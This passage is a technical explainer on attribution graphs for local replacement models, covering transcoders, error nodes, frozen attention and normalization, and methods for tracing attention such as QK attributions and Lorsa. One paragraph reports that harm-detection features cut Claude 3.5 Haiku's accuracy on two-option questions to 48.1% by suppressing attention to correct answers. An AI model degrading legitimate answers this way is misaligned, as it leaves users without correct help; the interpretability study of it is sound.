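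The CLT formulas of Ameisen and colleagues have no biases, but the transcoders for FLUX have them in both encoder and decoder, and FLUX's attention layers have them too. FLUX also scales and shifts the vectors entering each sublayer by amounts that depend on the denoising step and a summary of the prompt, so these amounts are constant once the prompt and step are fixed. For each target feature, the researchers add up everything these biases and shifts contribute to its preactivation and leave the total out of the graph. The edges account for the rest of the preactivation.

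The MLP errors are constants too, but they keep their own nodes because they show where the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. For the same reason, the researchers count the decoder bias as part of the reconstruction. Suppose the toy's transcoder had a decoder bias of (0, 1). At B, where $f$ is off, it would then reproduce the MLP output exactly and the error would be zero. If the bias counted as error, the error node at B would still contain (0, 1), which would suggest that the transcoder had reproduced none of the output.

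On a GPU, recomputing attention from the stored pattern gives a slightly different output from the original because of rounding. The model uses 16-bit numbers, and the original attention code adds them in a different order. The researchers therefore store the difference for each block and stream and add it back as a constant. This constant resembles an error term, but it corrects for rounding rather than for a transcoder's imperfect fit.

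Some drift remains when the model runs forward, because each block's rounding differences alter the input to the next. On one representative prompt, the average absolute difference at the deepest replaced block was about 0.006 in the image stream and 0.018 in the text stream. The researchers also generated images for 512 prompts, using the local replacement model at only one of the four denoising steps, and compared the final latents, the compressed representations that FLUX decodes into images. The average cosine similarity with the original latents was 0.985 when the replacement ran at the first step and 1.000 when it ran at the last. Differences introduced at the first step can grow over the three remaining steps, which use the ordinary model.

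The code has to compute every transcoder to run the model forward this way. When tracing edges, it can return the stored MLP outputs instead, because they equal the reconstruction plus the error on the original input. The 32 transcoders, with about 304 million parameters each, can then stay off the GPU, which saves a lot of memory.

Tracing is still slow because a feature can be active at any of 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. The researchers limited each graph to 1,000 backward passes. A typical graph took about 40 minutes on an H100 GPU, including a validation test. Features that they found but didn't trace further go into "truncation-error" nodes. These look like ordinary error nodes, but the transcoder did capture the contributions they contain. Running more backward passes therefore helps when truncation errors dominate a graph, but reducing MLP errors requires better transcoders.

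In each block, FLUX's attention joins the queries, keys and values of the text and image streams, so a single pattern covers all 1,536 positions. The local replacement model stores this pattern but recomputes the values from both streams, then applies each stream's own output matrix. A backward pass that starts at an image feature can therefore reach text features without any special formula. On the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph for an image feature representing red included three text features associated with "left". When the researchers swapped the two objects, three features associated with "right" replaced them.

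## What does the construction guarantee?

A local replacement model comes with two mathematical guarantees. On the prompt it was built for, it reproduces every residual stream, attention output, MLP output and logit of the underlying model. Each feature's preactivation also equals the sum of the graph's edges into that feature, plus constants such as biases. Both guarantees hold for any transcoder, so neither is evidence that a particular transcoder is good.

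### Why every activation matches

The error terms keep the residual stream correct from one layer to the next. The full proof must also cover frozen attention and normalization, and it goes through the layers in order.

Before the first layer, both models' streams consist of the token embeddings, so they are equal. Now suppose that through the end of layer $\ell-1$, the replacement model's streams match the underlying model's at all positions, and its feature activations match those the researcher computed from the underlying model's streams.

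The attention heads of layer $\ell$ then read the same vectors in both models. The local replacement model divides these vectors by the stored denominators and averages them with the stored attention weights. The underlying model computed those denominators and weights from the same vectors, so the heads' outputs agree and the streams still match after attention.

The encoder at layer $\ell$ therefore reads the true stream and returns the activations already on record. The reconstruction adds up what these features and the earlier ones write to this layer, which gives the recorded $\hat y^\ell_c$. Adding the error term gives the new model's MLP output, $\tilde y^\ell_c$:

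$$\tilde y^\ell_c = \hat y^\ell_c + \bar e^{\,\ell}_c = \hat y^\ell_c + \left(y^\ell_c - \hat y^\ell_c\right) = y^\ell_c$$

So the MLP output and the stream leaving layer $\ell$ are correct, and the same argument applies to the next layer. After the last layer, the stored final denominator and the unembedding matrix turn identical streams into identical logits. The match covers everything except the MLP's neurons, which have no counterparts in the new model.

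The proof uses the error terms but not the freezing. If the local replacement model recomputed its attention patterns and normalization denominators, it would get the stored values again, because the streams it computes them from are already correct. Freezing is needed for the other guarantee, about sums.

The argument assumes exact arithmetic. On a GPU, rounding causes small differences, as the measurements on FLUX showed. A much larger difference means the code has a bug, such as an error term with the wrong sign, so checking the match is a useful test of an implementation.

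### Why the edges add up

The preactivation $u_t$ of a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$ is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the residual stream it reads, plus any encoder bias. That stream is the sum of the vectors that earlier components wrote. On the way to the target, each vector passes only through the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, and through frozen attention and normalization, which multiply it by constants. A researcher can therefore follow each vector separately and add up the results.

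Let $v_{\ell,c}$ be the vector that the backward pass from $t$ produces at position $c$, just after layer $\ell$. It equals the frozen Jacobian $J$ applied to the target's encoder vector. If a component adds some vector to the stream at that place, its contribution to $u_t$ is the dot product of the two. Writing $\mathrm{emb}_c$ for the embedding at position $c$ and collecting all the biases in $b_t$, this gives

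$$u_t = b_t + \sum_{c} \mathrm{emb}_c \cdot v_{0,c} + \sum_{\ell<\ell_t}\sum_{c} y^\ell_c \cdot v_{\ell,c}$$

Each MLP output is a reconstruction plus an error term, and each reconstruction is a sum of decoder vectors multiplied by activations. Substituting these in splits the last sum into one part for each feature $s$ and one for each error:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} W^{\ell_s\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},s}\cdot v_{\ell,c_s}, \qquad A_{e\to t} = \bar e^{\,\ell}_c\cdot v_{\ell,c}$$

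The expression on the left is the edge formula from the building procedure. It multiplies the source's activation by its decoder vectors, maps the result through the frozen Jacobian, and takes the dot product with the target's encoder. The error edge has no activation factor because the error vector already has its full size. Adding the embedding edges, feature edges, error edges and $b_t$ gives $u_t$ exactly. The same derivation works for a logit, with an unembedding vector in place of the encoder.

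Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, state the result for PLTs as $u_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$. The matching formula in Ameisen and colleagues gives only the weight where it should give the whole edge, though their text describes the sum correctly. Yang and colleagues applied the result to Gemma 3 4B, which receives an image as 256 extra tokens and lets image tokens also attend to later image tokens. The proof still holds because it requires only that the attention weights are constant, regardless of which tokens attend to which.

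Dunefsky and colleagues observe that their backward tracing multiplies an activation by a gradient, a familiar method called "input-times-gradient". This product is generally an approximation in a nonlinear network, but it is exact here because, with everything else frozen, the preactivation is a linear function of what the sources write, plus a constant.

The Jacobian can also be written out as a sum over paths:

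$$J_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t} = \sum_{p}\pi_1\pi_2\cdots\pi_n, \qquad n = \ell_t-\ell$$

Each path $p$ leads from the source's position to the target's and takes one step at each of the $n$ attention layers between them. If the step stays in the residual stream, its factor $\pi_i$ is the identity matrix. If it goes through head $k$ from position $c'$ to position $c$, the factor is the stored attention weight times the transpose of the head's copying matrix, divided by the stored denominator:

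$$\pi_i = \frac{\bar\alpha^{\,k}_{c,c'}}{\bar d_{c'}}\,M_k^{\top}$$

The transpose appears because $J$ carries the encoder vector backward. If the encoder reads a normalized stream, its vector is also divided by the normalization denominator at the start. No path runs through an MLP because the derivative treats MLP outputs as constants.

In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path that stays at one position has 13 choices at each layer, so ten layers give about 138 billion such paths. The backward pass adds up all the paths between two features, so the graph shows only their total. If one head contributes 2 and another contributes −2, the edge is zero, even though both heads are active.

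### Checking the sum on the toy model

In the two-token example, feature $g$ at position B had a preactivation of 2.2. Its encoder is (2, 1), and dividing by the stored length of 6 gives (0.333, 0.167). A vector written at A has one path to $g$, through the attention head, which gives it a weight of 0.8. A vector written at B reaches $g$ through both the residual stream, with a weight of 1, and the attention head, with a weight of 0.2, so it is multiplied by 1.2 in total.

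| Source | Vector written | Vector from the backward pass | Contribution to $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding A | (1, 2) | (0.267, 0.133) | 0.533 |
| Feature $f$ at A | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.267, 0.133) | 0.600 |
| Error A | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.267, 0.133) | 0.067 |
| Embedding B | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.800 |
| Error B | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.200 |
| Total | | | 2.200 |

Without the two error terms, and with the denominator still at 6, the total would be 1.933, so about 12% of $g$'s input would be missing. If the denominator also changed, every number in the last column would change.

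These contributions are direct effects. The preactivation of $f$ at A is 3, all of it from the embedding at A, so the embedding also influences $g$ through $f$. The error at A has no incoming edge, although the true MLP computed its output from the same embedding.

Direct effects can be a small part of what a feature does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes features in a Qwen-3 model that correspond to a word it is about to use, such as "accountant", and help it choose "an" over "a". When the researchers multiplied these features by five on examples the model had got wrong, the correct article became much more likely in the cases that needed "an". When they repeated the test with all other features held at their original values, leaving only direct effects, the changes were much weaker and made the correct article less likely as often as more likely. The direct edges into a logit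 sum correctly, but they would have shown little of this influence.

The sum is also exact only while the graph contains every edge. *DifFRACT* compared the sum of the incoming edges with the preactivation minus its constants for 86 target features in FLUX, after discarding contributions smaller than 0.001 to keep the graphs manageable. The sums were off by an average of 7.9% for image-stream features and 5.1% for text-stream features. Rounding explained little of this, since tracing four targets again at higher precision changed the gap by at most 0.35 percentage points. In graphs pruned to a readable size, the average gaps were 12.4% and 9.1%.

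### Why a perfect match is no evidence for the features

Neither proof depends on how well the transcoder works. Suppose its thresholds are so high that no feature ever activates. Every reconstruction is then zero, and every error term equals the whole MLP output. The local replacement model still reproduces all the streams and logits, because each reconstruction plus its error term still equals the true MLP output.

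The edges still add up. In the toy model, the error at A would become (2, 1), and its contribution to $g$ would rise from 0.067 to 0.667. The other three contributions would stay at 0.533, 0.800 and 0.200, for the same total of 2.2. The graph would contain no features in the first layer, so it would not explain what the MLP did there.

The contributions can also sum to the correct total when a feature is wrong, so the sum doesn't confirm even the sign of an individual edge. If $f$ had the decoder (−5, 7) instead of (0.5, 0.5), it would write (−15, 21) at A, and the error term would have to be (17, −20) to compensate. The contribution of $f$ to $g$ would be −1.2 and that of the error 1.867. The total would again be 2.2, but $f$ would now appear to suppress $g$ instead of promoting it.

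In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) obtained the same exactness without a transcoder by freezing the nonlinear part of the MLPs' activation functions along with attention and normalization. For a given text, this reduces the whole model to one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final output vector, with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. The method needs no training, and Golden applied it to six model families, including a compressed 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3.

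*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits in Llama 3.1 8B with the MLPs' own neurons as nodes. The method changes only the backward pass, so the forward pass necessarily matches the original model's. This match can't show whether neurons are good units for explaining a model.

The same problem arises with other attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs. Some researchers score these methods by checking whether the attributions add up to the change in output they are meant to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to have this property "pass trivially".

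By contrast, the 50% agreement between the 18-layer model and its uncorrected replacement model is evidence about the CLT, because the construction doesn't force them to agree. For a local replacement model, a researcher has to look at quantities that a bad transcoder would change, such as the share of a feature's input that comes from error terms. In the toy example, that share for $g$ is 12% with the original transcoder and 39% with the empty one.

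### Where the linearity ends

The exact sum applies to a feature's preactivation, which then passes through a threshold to give its activation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes each feature's activation as linear in the earlier nodes, but Ameisen and colleagues specify that only the preactivation is strictly linear.

Suppose the embedding at A in the toy changes from (1, 2) to (1, 1.4) while all stored values stay fixed. The preactivation of $f$ falls from 3 to 2.4, below its threshold of 2.5, so $f$ switches off. As a result, $g$ drops from 2.2 to 1.52, whereas it would have dropped only to 2.0 if the activation of $f$ had fallen in step with its preactivation.

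Other activation rules can also make features depend on each other. The transcoders of Yang and colleagues keep only the 48 largest features for each token, so a feature can switch off without any change in its own preactivation if another feature overtakes it.

Since the sum doesn't involve the threshold, it also works for features that are off. At B, the preactivation of $f$ is 2, all from the embedding there, which is 0.5 below the threshold. FLUX decomposes preactivations partly for this reason.

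*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) raises a more general objection while discussing its own graphs, which it builds by splitting up a model's weights. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another, but not the function that connects them, so the graph alone isn't enough to compute the model's output. Graphs of local replacement models avoid part of this problem. If feature $f$ has activation 3 and its edge to feature $g$ is 0.6, the weight between them is 0.2, which predicts how $g$ would respond in the local replacement model if $f$ rose to 4. But the edges don't include the features' thresholds, and the graph omits features that were off, so it can't show which features would switch on after a larger change.

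### One prompt and one point

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which imitates a complicated function near a chosen point. Both match the original at that point and diverge from it further away. The comparison slightly overstates the guarantee, because a local replacement model is only sure to match the original's value at the point, while a first-order Taylor approximation also matches its slope.

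The function $x \cdot x$ shows how freezing differs from a first-order Taylor approximation. At $x = 3$ its value is 9 and its slope is 6, so the Taylor approximation is $9 + 6(x-3)$. Freezing one factor at 3 gives $3x$, which also equals 9 at that point but has a slope of 3. At $x = 3.1$, the true value is 9.61, the Taylor approximation gives 9.6 and the frozen version gives 9.3. Attention has a similar structure, since it multiplies weights by copied vectors and both depend on the residual stream.

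The frozen version has the advantage that its slope times the input gives the whole value, 3 × 3 = 9. The true slope times the input gives 6 × 3 = 18, so the Taylor approximation has to subtract a constant 9. Golden found the same contrast in language models, where the ordinary Jacobian times the embeddings didn't reproduce the output, while the frozen Jacobian did, but only at the exact input. Arora and colleagues instead correct the double counting by halving the gradient where the MLP multiplies two vectors element by element, which turns 18 back into 9 in the example.

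The transcoder is another reason slopes can be wrong in a local replacement model. It may match an MLP's output on the prompt and still respond differently when its input changes. With an empty transcoder, the MLP outputs wouldn't respond at all. Researchers therefore have to measure how closely the local replacement model and the original model match in their responses to the same perturbation.

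Each prompt needs its own local replacement model. Even after adding one token to the end of a prompt, the researcher must run the underlying model again to get the new position's attention weights, normalization denominators and error terms. The values stored for earlier positions remain correct if each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. A claim about a class of prompts therefore needs many local replacement models, as in Goodfire's test with different years.

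## What is lost when attention patterns are frozen?

Freezing the attention patterns keeps the graph's edges linear, but it also removes the computation that produced the patterns. The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens, but not why a head attended to one token rather than another.

### Two circuits in every head

In their 2021 paper on transformer circuits, Elhage and colleagues wrote attention in a form that separates these two matters. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head adds to position $i$

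$$\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x\right)$$

The product $W_O W_V$ is the head's copying matrix, also called the *OV circuit*. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the *QK circuit*. It computes an attention score from the stream at the attending position (the query side) and the stream at the attended position (the key side), which determines how much the head attends to each position.

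The separation has odd consequences in very small models. Suppose a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". Its attention depends on "keep" and the current word, but the information it copies depends only on "keep". The head can't make "mind" more likely only after "in" and "bay" only after "at", so it also makes "bay" more likely after "keep … in".

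Elhage and colleagues justified studying the circuits separately by imagining running the model twice. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. In a model with only attention layers and no normalization, the second run's logits are a linear function of the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders to extend this method to models with MLPs.

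Freezing keeps some interactions between heads and drops others. An earlier head's output can become part of what a later head copies, and the two then act like one combined head. The local replacement model keeps this interaction as a path through both heads. An earlier head's output can also change a later head's queries or keys, and so change where it attends, but freezing removes this effect entirely. Elhage and colleagues found that this effect gives second-layer heads much more expressive attention patterns.

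In the two-token example, the head at B put a weight of 0.8 on A. If a change to A's key lowered that weight to 0.5, the preactivation of $g$ would fall from 2.2 to 2.0, even if the denominator stayed at 6. In the local replacement model, the weight stays at 0.8 however the key changes, so the graph has no edge for this effect.

In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which otherwise works well, the word "National" has almost no influence on the prediction "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly contributes by affecting attention patterns, which the graph can't show. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still lists attention routing as outside the explanation.

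### When attention is the whole story

Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which the interesting step didn't depend on attention patterns. They also found many prompts for which leaving out how attention patterns are computed made their graphs "essentially useless", and described two of them.

The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for the token "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally" and to the "Sally" logit. The graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier.

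The missing part is a well-known mechanism called *induction*. An earlier head copies information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", marking that position as one that follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a later head's query matches this mark in the QK circuit, so the head attends to "Sally" and copies it. Older methods could recover this mechanism in two-layer attention-only models, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is a kind of regression in this respect.

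The other prompt asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", from the token "B" itself, and from features that promote saying "B". None of these explains how the model picked out 1945 as correct.

On further investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they mattered. The researchers conjectured that the final position attends to the tokens marked as correct and copies the letter from there. But they couldn't rule out alternatives, such as the model using a shared label to bind "B" to "1945" and attending straight to the letter.

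The usual test of a graph built with frozen attention misses the same attention effects as the graph. Researchers suppress or strengthen a feature and measure what changes downstream, but the standard version of the test also holds attention patterns at their recorded values. A feature that works only by redirecting attention therefore has no effect in the test and no edge in the graph, so the two agree because both omit its influence. Researchers can detect that influence only if they let attention change during the test.

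### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied much of the explanation that is lost when attention patterns are frozen. Their method relies on attention scores, before softmax, being linear in each of the query-side and key-side streams. Writing both streams as sums of sparse autoencoder features therefore splits the score into contributions from pairs of features, one from each stream.

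Let $d_i$ be the decoder vector of feature $i$, $a_i$ its activation at the query position and $a'_j$ the activation of feature $j$ at the key position. The SAE's bias is $b$, and $\varepsilon_q$ and $\varepsilon_k$ are what the SAE missed at each position. The score is

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon_q\Big)^{\!\top} W_Q^\top W_K \Big(\sum_j a'_j d_j + b + \varepsilon_k\Big)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of features, $a_i\,a'_j\,d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,d_j$, plus terms that involve a bias or an error. Kamath and colleagues call these terms *QK attributions*. They add up exactly to the score, and a researcher can rank them from largest to smallest.

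Suppose one feature is active on each side, with activations 2 and 3, and the fixed factor between them is 0.2. Their pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.2 to the score. With invented values for the other terms, the whole score might split as follows.

| | Key feature | Key bias | Key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Query bias | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Query error | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

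The total is 2.0, of which the two features together account for 1.2. The query bias contributes another 0.4 through the key feature, so the head favours that feature somewhat whatever the query. With 100 active features on each side, the table would have 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

Kamath and colleagues' method explains attention scores rather than attention weights, and softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at every position. Suppose one position has a score of 2, including a contribution of 1.2, and the only other position has a score of 0.6. The weight on the first position is then 0.80, and removing the contribution lowers it to 0.55. If the other score were −3, the same removal would lower the weight only from 0.993 to 0.978. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may therefore need to know why it didn't attend to others.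 Kamath and colleagues can compute the negative contributions at those other positions, but they have to look for the important ones by hand.

Some features of a model's architecture complicate the analysis. If the model normalizes the residual stream before computing queries and keys, the normalization has to be made linear first. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so the attention score contains positional information that isn't in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position in the "Sally" example for later work.

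### Which heads carry an edge

Explaining one head's attention is useful only if the researcher knows which head to look at. An edge between two transcoder features gives only the total over all attention paths between them. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, so a researcher can't measure each one. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem, because their features are still separated by many attention layers.

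Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by placing features at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one attention layer. They tried three ways to do this:

- *Multi-token transcoders* replace an attention layer with features that move between positions along weighted combinations of the original heads' patterns.
- SAEs trained on the output of each attention layer add nodes between one layer's heads and the next's.
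- SAEs trained on the residual stream describe everything that passes from one layer to the next.

The first two options replace attention outputs as well as MLP outputs, so each layer adds another reconstruction error to the residual stream. These errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. Kamath and colleagues chose a residual-stream SAE because it reconstructs the true stream separately at each layer, which avoids this buildup.

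An edge between SAE features in adjacent layers then has three parts, which run through attention, through the MLP and along the residual stream. The attention part is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\,v_s\right)\bar\alpha^{\,h}_{p_t,p_s}$$

The source feature has activation $a_s$, decoder vector $v_s$ and position $p_s$, and the target has $a_t$, $v_t$ and $p_t$. The matrices $O_h V_h$ are head $h$'s OV circuit, and $\bar\alpha^{\,h}_{p_t,p_s}$ is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Each term of the sum is that head's *head loading* for the edge. Several heads in the same layer can still contribute to the same edge, but chains of heads can't. A researcher picks an edge, finds the heads with large loadings, and reads their QK attributions at the source and target positions.

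Using SAEs instead of transcoders makes attribution through MLPs nonlinear. An edge now runs through all the neurons of the MLP itself, so it may be hard to interpret or hold only for the exact prompt. This problem originally led researchers to move from SAEs to transcoders. The graph also no longer describes a replacement model, because Kamath and colleagues use the SAE's encoder only to find out which features are active, whereas a transcoder's encoder is part of the network that the graph depicts.

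### What the missing step turned out to be

On the "Sally" prompt, the attention heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" combined two heuristics, attending to name tokens in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. At the first "Sally", other heads had matched a query feature for first names with key features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and so brought over the information that this was an aunt's name.

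To test this account, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They scaled the features for an aunt's or uncle's name on the "Sally" token only in those heads' QK circuits, which left the copied information unchanged. When they removed the features, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

The researchers probably needed to change so many heads because later heads compensated, attending to "Sally" when the earlier ones stopped. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. A test with frozen attention can therefore exaggerate how much a few heads matter in the normal model.

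For the multiple-choice prompt, the relevant heads generally tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers suppressed these features on option B's tokens and added them to A's or C's, the model's answer changed accordingly. This supports the earlier conjecture that the model marks an option as correct and attends to the mark, but it doesn't fully explain how the model marks that option. The graph suggests that features for 1945 as the end of the war combine with features from the question, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

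A question about a banana's colour shows more clearly what a graph without heads can miss. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, broadly similar features on the "banana" token feed the feature that leads to the answer, so the difference comes from the heads rather than the source features. One group, called concordance heads, carries the edge for yellow, and another, called discordance heads, carries it for red. Pairing "banana" with "yellow" raises the scores of the first group and lowers those of the second, while pairing it with "red" does the opposite.

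When Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side, attention shifted between the two groups of heads and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the right colour or sum and then compares it with the one stated.

Negative interactions can matter as much as positive ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to 129 two-option questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly until the researchers added a statement of harmful intent to each, which lowered its accuracy to 48.1%. Key-side features for detected harm interacted with a query-side refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that single feature raised accuracy to 93%.

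### Replacing attention as well as the MLPs

Transcoders made MLPs readable, so an obvious next step is to train a readable substitute for attention. The preliminary note *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes several attempts at Anthropic. In the most ambitious, the researchers trained a layer with many simple heads to reproduce a real attention layer. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the researchers couldn't overcome the difficulties of training the layer.

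The researchers had more success with multi-token transcoders, though these take their attention patterns from the original heads and so can't explain them. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They took this as evidence for *attention superposition*, in which one unit of attention is spread over several heads. If so, the QK circuit of any single head gives a partial and possibly misleading account.

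The team also added SAEs for attention outputs to graphs built with cross-layer transcoders. The graphs then showed the layer and position of each attention step, but they were only moderately easier to interpret, because the new features were often easy to guess from the existing ones. In another attempt, the team learned matched pairs of query and key features directly from attention patterns, but had difficulty reproducing the patterns with a reasonably small number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance.

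Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, replaces a whole attention layer, including its QK circuits. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it to predict the layer's output from its input. Each Lorsa head copies information along a single direction, and only the most active heads at each position contribute. For Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced a 32-head layer with about 32,000 Lorsa heads, of which 128 are active per token.

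The researchers recovered more specific versions of known heads, such as one that performs induction only for the word "you". Three Lorsa heads together identified the first number in "36+62=". One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4 to 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three. In automated interpretability tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads scored better than SAE features in six comparisons, worse in three, and the same in 15.

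Lorsa's QK circuits are less readable than its OV circuits. Reducing the dimension of the QK circuits hurt performance, so He and colleagues kept it at full size and made groups of heads share a circuit, which leaves 256 separate QK circuits for 32,000 heads. Most heads were also inactive, and early attempts to find heads that shape each other's queries or keys failed. Induction depends on this kind of interaction, so Lorsa doesn't yet recover everything that freezing removes.

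Lorsa can still be used in attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which the same research group combines Lorsa with transcoders, with active Lorsa heads appearing as nodes alongside the transcoder features. The group calls this combination a complete replacement model.

*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) splits up the layer further, replacing every component of GPT-2 with one of three kinds of transcoder, for the query-key circuit, the value circuit and the MLP. The query-key transcoder has separate features for queries and keys, with about 10 to 20 active per token, and uses them to reconstruct each head's query and key vectors. The dot product of these vectors, divided by 8, gives the attention score, so a researcher can trace a score to particular features within the replacement model. But each layer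 now has several sources of reconstruction error, including errors in where the heads attend, so errors are likely to build up here too, as they did for Kamath and colleagues.

### Simplifying the attention, or tracing it directly

Another option is to change the underlying model so that there is less attention to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues added a gate to every connection between two positions in every head. The query and key determine the probability that the gate is open, and a closed gate blocks the connection. Further training reduced the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss near a target.

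GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention connections, with a target loss of 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25 originally. On a task that required copying a letter sequence, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the correct answer, compared with 61 heads in the original.

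The researchers then trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2. To find how much an edge depends on one head, they blocked that head and measured how much the edge changed. This avoids listing paths, although a path through two heads counts towards both. Across ten pruned graphs, 90% of an edge's attribution came from 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Each graph took several minutes instead of several hours, because closed connections contribute nothing and can be skipped.

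On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the attribution between "large" and "small" in the sparse retrained model, compared with more than forty in the original. Features for "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys of those five heads. But the resulting graph explains the retrained model, and the two models' similar losses don't show that the original solves the task with the same heads.

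ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), works on the original model and needs no replacement. It starts with a head that attends from one token to another and uses singular value decomposition to split the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side. Whatever an earlier component writes along one of these directions is a candidate signal. The method ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold.

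After each removal, the method recomputes the softmax over all positions, so it accounts for the competition between positions that has to be inspected manually with QK attributions. It then repeats these steps for the heads that sent the signals. An earlier version used a linear stand-in for softmax and produced much larger circuits. On a task in which Gemma 2 2B must choose the correct name from two, the average circuit shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges.

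In an automated test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted them better than chance, but only 31% did in Gemma 2 2B. ACC++ also treats each MLP as a single node, so unlike a local replacement model, it explains why heads attend but not what the MLPs compute.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) also study the space that queries and keys share. They split it into components of a few dimensions each. Attention scores are high when the features of a query and a key align within one of these components.

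### Why single heads are hard to explain

All these methods depend on finding the right unit of attention, and a single head often isn't the right one. Luger, Kamath and colleagues built a tool for examining how a head behaves across ordinary text rather than on one prompt (*HeadVis*, 2026). They returned to the head that selected the answer in the multiple-choice example. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also attended to relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers, with different features in each case. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, but they couldn't define that function precisely enough to test it.

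Another head clearly had three unrelated functions. It linked the two halves of a split year such as 1776, linked the pieces of long words, and attended from one line break to an earlier one. For years, it attended strongly only up to 1986. The attention patterns didn't reveal this cutoff, and neither did QK attributions for individual years, which suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999. So an accurate account of a head on one prompt can be a poor guide to what it does on another.

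Luger et al. are more cautious than Jermyn et al. about attention superposition. They suspect that it occurs but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. He et al. found that about a quarter of Lorsa's units were spread over several of the original heads, but Lorsa is a trained substitute and may divide the computation differently from the original model.

Even a correctly identified unit may be hard to describe. A transcoder feature reads along one direction, whereas an attention score can depend on many directions in both the query and the key. Multi-token transcoders, SAEs on attention outputs and Lorsa all simplify the copying side of attention to one direction per feature. They may therefore split a single behaviour, such as copying any repeated word, into many features. They also don't make it simpler to explain why a head attends where it does.

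## Why freeze the normalization denominators, and at what cost?

A normalization denominator is a single number for each token position and normalization step, so freezing it leaves much less unexplained than freezing an attention pattern does. But the denominator rescales the next component's entire input, so holding it constant can make the local replacement model mispredict the effect of switching off a feature.

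### Only the division is nonlinear

For a vector $x$ with $n$ entries, the two common kinds of normalization are

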